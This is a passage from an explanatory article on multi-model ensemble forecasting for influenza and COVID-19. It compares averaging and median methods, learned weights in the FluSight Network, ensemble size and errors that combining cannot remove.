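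Suppose one team is certain of 100 admissions and another is certain of 200. If the outcome is 150, each team has a CRPS of 50, while a combined forecast that gives each number a 50% chance has a CRPS of 25. If the outcome is 300, the teams' average CRPS is 150 and the combined forecast's is 125. In both cases, combining lowers the average score by 25. Combining doesn't improve the score if all teams submit the same forecast.

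Averaging probabilities also widens the forecast. Krüger proves that if each individual forecast has the right amount of uncertainty on average, the combined forecast is underconfident. One remedy is to recalibrate the combined forecast. Rumack and colleagues found that this worked better for influenza forecasts than recalibrating each model before combining them.

### What the median gains and gives up

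The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' forecasts for CDC, originally averaged their quantiles but switched to the median in July 2020 (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*). Teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's data briefly contained a huge spike in deaths, and forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude.

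If five teams forecast 90, 100, 110, 120 and 5,000 deaths, the average is 1,084 but the median is 110. The median would stay at 110 even if the last team had forecast 50,000.

But the median can do worse than the average team. Suppose three teams give single-number forecasts of 100, 100 and 190 admissions, and the outcome is 200. They miss by 100, 100 and 10, an average of 70. The median forecast, 100, misses by 100, while the mean forecast, 130, misses by 70. A forecast that averages the teams' values at each quantile can't have a worse WIS than the teams' average WIS, but a median can when most teams are wrong in the same direction.

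*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods using FluSight teams' forecasts from 2021–22 and 2022–23.

| Forecast | Relative WIS | 50% coverage | 95% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMU-TimeSeries, the best single model | 0.68 | 40% | 85% |
| Average of probabilities | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of each quantile | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
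| Average of each quantile | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 50% | 78% |

Averaging probabilities did best of the three methods, mainly because its wider intervals made up for the teams' overconfidence. The central forecasts improved much less, with errors only 5–9% below the baseline's for all three methods. The wide intervals helped most in 2022–23, which had an unusually early and large peak. Shandross and colleagues expect them to be a disadvantage in milder seasons. Two seasons are too few to settle which method CDC should use.

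### Consistency across places

Combined forecasts stand out more for their consistency than for their average scores. In 2022–23, FluSight's combined forecast ranked fifth overall, but Mathis and colleagues found that it matched or beat the baseline in all 52 states and territories. No single model did so, and even CMU-TimeSeries, which ranked second overall, did worse than the baseline in seven.

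In 2021–22, the combined forecast ranked second and matched or beat the baseline in 47 places, while no single model beat the baseline in more than 40. In both 2021–22 and 2022–23, the combined forecast's relative WIS varied less from place to place than any team's, ranging from 0.63 to 1.00 in the second season.

In each season, the combined forecast also ranked in the better half of all forecasts for the same place, date and horizon about 79% of the time. Some teams were much less predictable. Seven models in 2021–22 and five in 2022–23 had most of their forecasts in either the best quarter or the worst.

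A median always lies among the teams' forecasts, so it will rarely be the worst. That alone can't explain why the median did about as well as the baseline or better everywhere, because a median of bad forecasts would still be bad. In most places, some teams must have forecast too high while others forecast too low, so their errors partly canceled.

Combined forecasts of COVID-19 in Europe also beat most models. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports that the combined forecast of deaths beat at least three-quarters of the models in 30 of 32 countries, but beat every model in only eight. The combined forecast of cases beat at least three-quarters of the models in 22 countries and every model in three.

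### The FluSight Network's learned weights

A plain average gives a poor model as much influence as a good one, so an obvious improvement is to give more weight to models with better records. *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* (Yamana, Kandula and Shaman, 2017) reports that, in a test on past influenza seasons, a weighted combination of 21 methods was more accurate overall than any one of them and less likely to produce a very poor forecast.

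Four teams formed the FluSight Network in 2017 to combine their flu forecasts in real time. They first used their 21 models to forecast seven past seasons, relying as far as possible only on data available at the time. According to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, the network then applied the EM algorithm to these forecasts to set each model's weight in the combined forecast.

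This method can start from equal weights. For each past forecast, it calculates each model's share of the combined probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. If two equally weighted models gave that outcome probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, the first model's share is 80%. Each model's average share over all past forecasts becomes its new weight, and the calculation repeats until the weights stop changing.

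The network tested several levels of detail by cross-validation, leaving out one season at a time. The table shows the average skill.

| Separate weights for each | Number of weights | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 21 | 0.400 |
| Model and type of target (weekly or seasonal) | 42 | 0.406 |
| Model and target | 147 | 0.404 |
| Model, target and region | 1,617 | 0.400 |

The version with 1,617 weights did no better than the one with 21, probably because of overfitting. The network chose the version with 42 weights before the 2017–18 season began.

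Only 11 of the 21 models received a meaningful weight. The most accurate single model, Delphi-Stat, received none, because it was a combination of other Delphi models in the pool. A model's weight therefore depends on what it adds to the others and is a poor measure of the model's accuracy.

In 2017–18, the weighted forecast had a skill of 0.337, compared with 0.321 for CDC's simple average of 28 submitted models, which means it typically gave about 5% more probability to the range around the outcome. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because more than two-thirds of the models in CDC's average were not in the network's pool. But the weighted forecast also beat an equally weighted average of the network's own models, so learning the weights seems to have helped.

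The weighted forecast was also consistent. The network compared it with the leading model from each of the four teams and with CDC's average, on 77 combinations of target and region, and it was the only one of the six that never came last. Only one entry beat it in that season's contest, and that entry was also a combination, made from human forecasts. CDC used the network's forecast in its internal planning and public communication in 2018–19.

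### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Learned weights worked less reliably for COVID-19. Ray and colleagues chose the ten models with the best relative weighted interval score (WIS) over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. From May 2021 to March 2022, their combined forecast was more accurate than an equally weighted median for deaths but less accurate for cases.

A few models forecast deaths consistently well, so their past scores were a good guide to their future accuracy. Deaths also follow cases, so good models could use case counts to detect a change in direction early. Forecasters of cases had no such signal, and the best model kept changing. In July 2021, only the Karlen-pypm model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. The weights shifted towards it just as the wave was ending, when it predicted further growth and had the worst score.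 Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave that winter.

Economists call the success of equal weights the "forecast combination puzzle", because in theory the best weights should always do at least as well. One explanation is that organisers must estimate those weights from limited data, and errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy by more than unequal weights would improve it. Equal weights may also be close to ideal. Krüger shows that, under the scores he studied, they are the best fixed weights if all member forecasts are equally accurate on average and every pair differs by the same amount.

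These results help explain why weighting the models worked for the FluSight Network. It had seven seasons of forecasts from a fixed set of models, whereas teams in a new epidemic join and drop out and have short forecasting records.

### How many models, and how different

Combining just a few models brings most of the benefit. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) built combinations of every size from past influenza and COVID-19 forecasts. Every combination of more than three models beat the baseline. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved average accuracy by only 2% but cut the spread in scores between combinations (the interquartile range) by 56.5%. An organiser with seven models can therefore worry much less about which ones they are.

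Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found similar results for COVID-19 in five European countries. Most of the improvement came by the time four models were combined. They point out that large combinations have similar scores partly because they share many members. But the spread in scores also shrank among small combinations, some of which had no members in common.

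Combining only the best models doesn't seem to work better than combining every model. Becker and colleagues selected the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, and found no consistent advantage over the median of all the models. Fox and colleagues had more success choosing models that had worked well together. Those groups beat random groups of the same size 88% of the time, compared with 63% for groups of the best individual models. But the best-chosen group of four did only about as well as the full combination. Organisers who select carefully may be able to manage with fewer teams, but they have little reason to turn teams away.

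Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing mechanistic and statistical models, or from combining models whose forecasts were further apart. Krüger showed that the gain from combining equals the members' disagreement, so diversity should help when groups have the same average accuracy. In practice, though, a model may disagree with the others because it is worse. Krüger's result also applies to averaged probabilities, while Becker and colleagues mainly used medians. They had few groups made up of a single type of model, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

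### Errors that combining can't remove

Combining forecasts cancels only the errors that differ between teams. Suppose each team's forecast typically misses by 100 admissions, and the correlation between any two teams' errors is 0.5. The average of four teams' forecasts typically misses by 79, and the average of 20 by 72. Adding more teams cannot bring the typical miss below about 71, which helps explain why accuracy improves so little after the first few models.

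Teams share errors because they use the same counts and learn from the same past seasons. If hospitals report too few admissions, most forecasts start too low. In 2024–25, many of the best models predicted the downturn too early, and combining them could not correct that.

Teams can also share a tendency to be overconfident. If most teams' intervals are too narrow, the median forecast's will be too. Ray and colleagues found that the median's 95% intervals were usually about as wide as a typical team's.

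Averaging can also flatten a peak. Suppose three teams each expect a peak of 1,000 admissions, in weeks 10, 12 and 14 respectively, and 700 admissions two weeks before and after their peak. Their average is 800 for week 12 and lower for weeks 10 and 14. A hospital that read the average as a forecast of the peak would plan for 800 admissions, although every team expected 1,000. Asking teams directly for the height of the peak, as FluSight did in the ILI seasons, avoids this problem.

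The peak is still hard to forecast, even when teams' forecasts are combined. In 2017–18, four to six weeks before the peak, the FluSight Network's forecast typically gave its eventual height a probability of only 0.05 or 0.06. From the peak week onwards, the probability was above 0.70, but by then the forecast was much less useful for planning.

Combined forecasts also react slowly when an epidemic changes speed, as FluSight's results showed. Near the peak, most models may still project that the recent rise will continue, and Ray and colleagues found that every method of combining COVID-19 forecasts tended to overshoot at that point. For case forecasts, weighting models by past performance made this worse, because it favored models that had done well by following the trend.

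A possible remedy is to change the weights with the phase of the epidemic. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, a combination that ranked models separately for different rates of spread beat the usual combinations. The simulated outbreaks all involved a new disease to which nobody was immune, so the method may not work as well for seasonal influenza. It also needs a current estimate of how fast the disease is spreading, which is hardest to get when the epidemic is changing direction.
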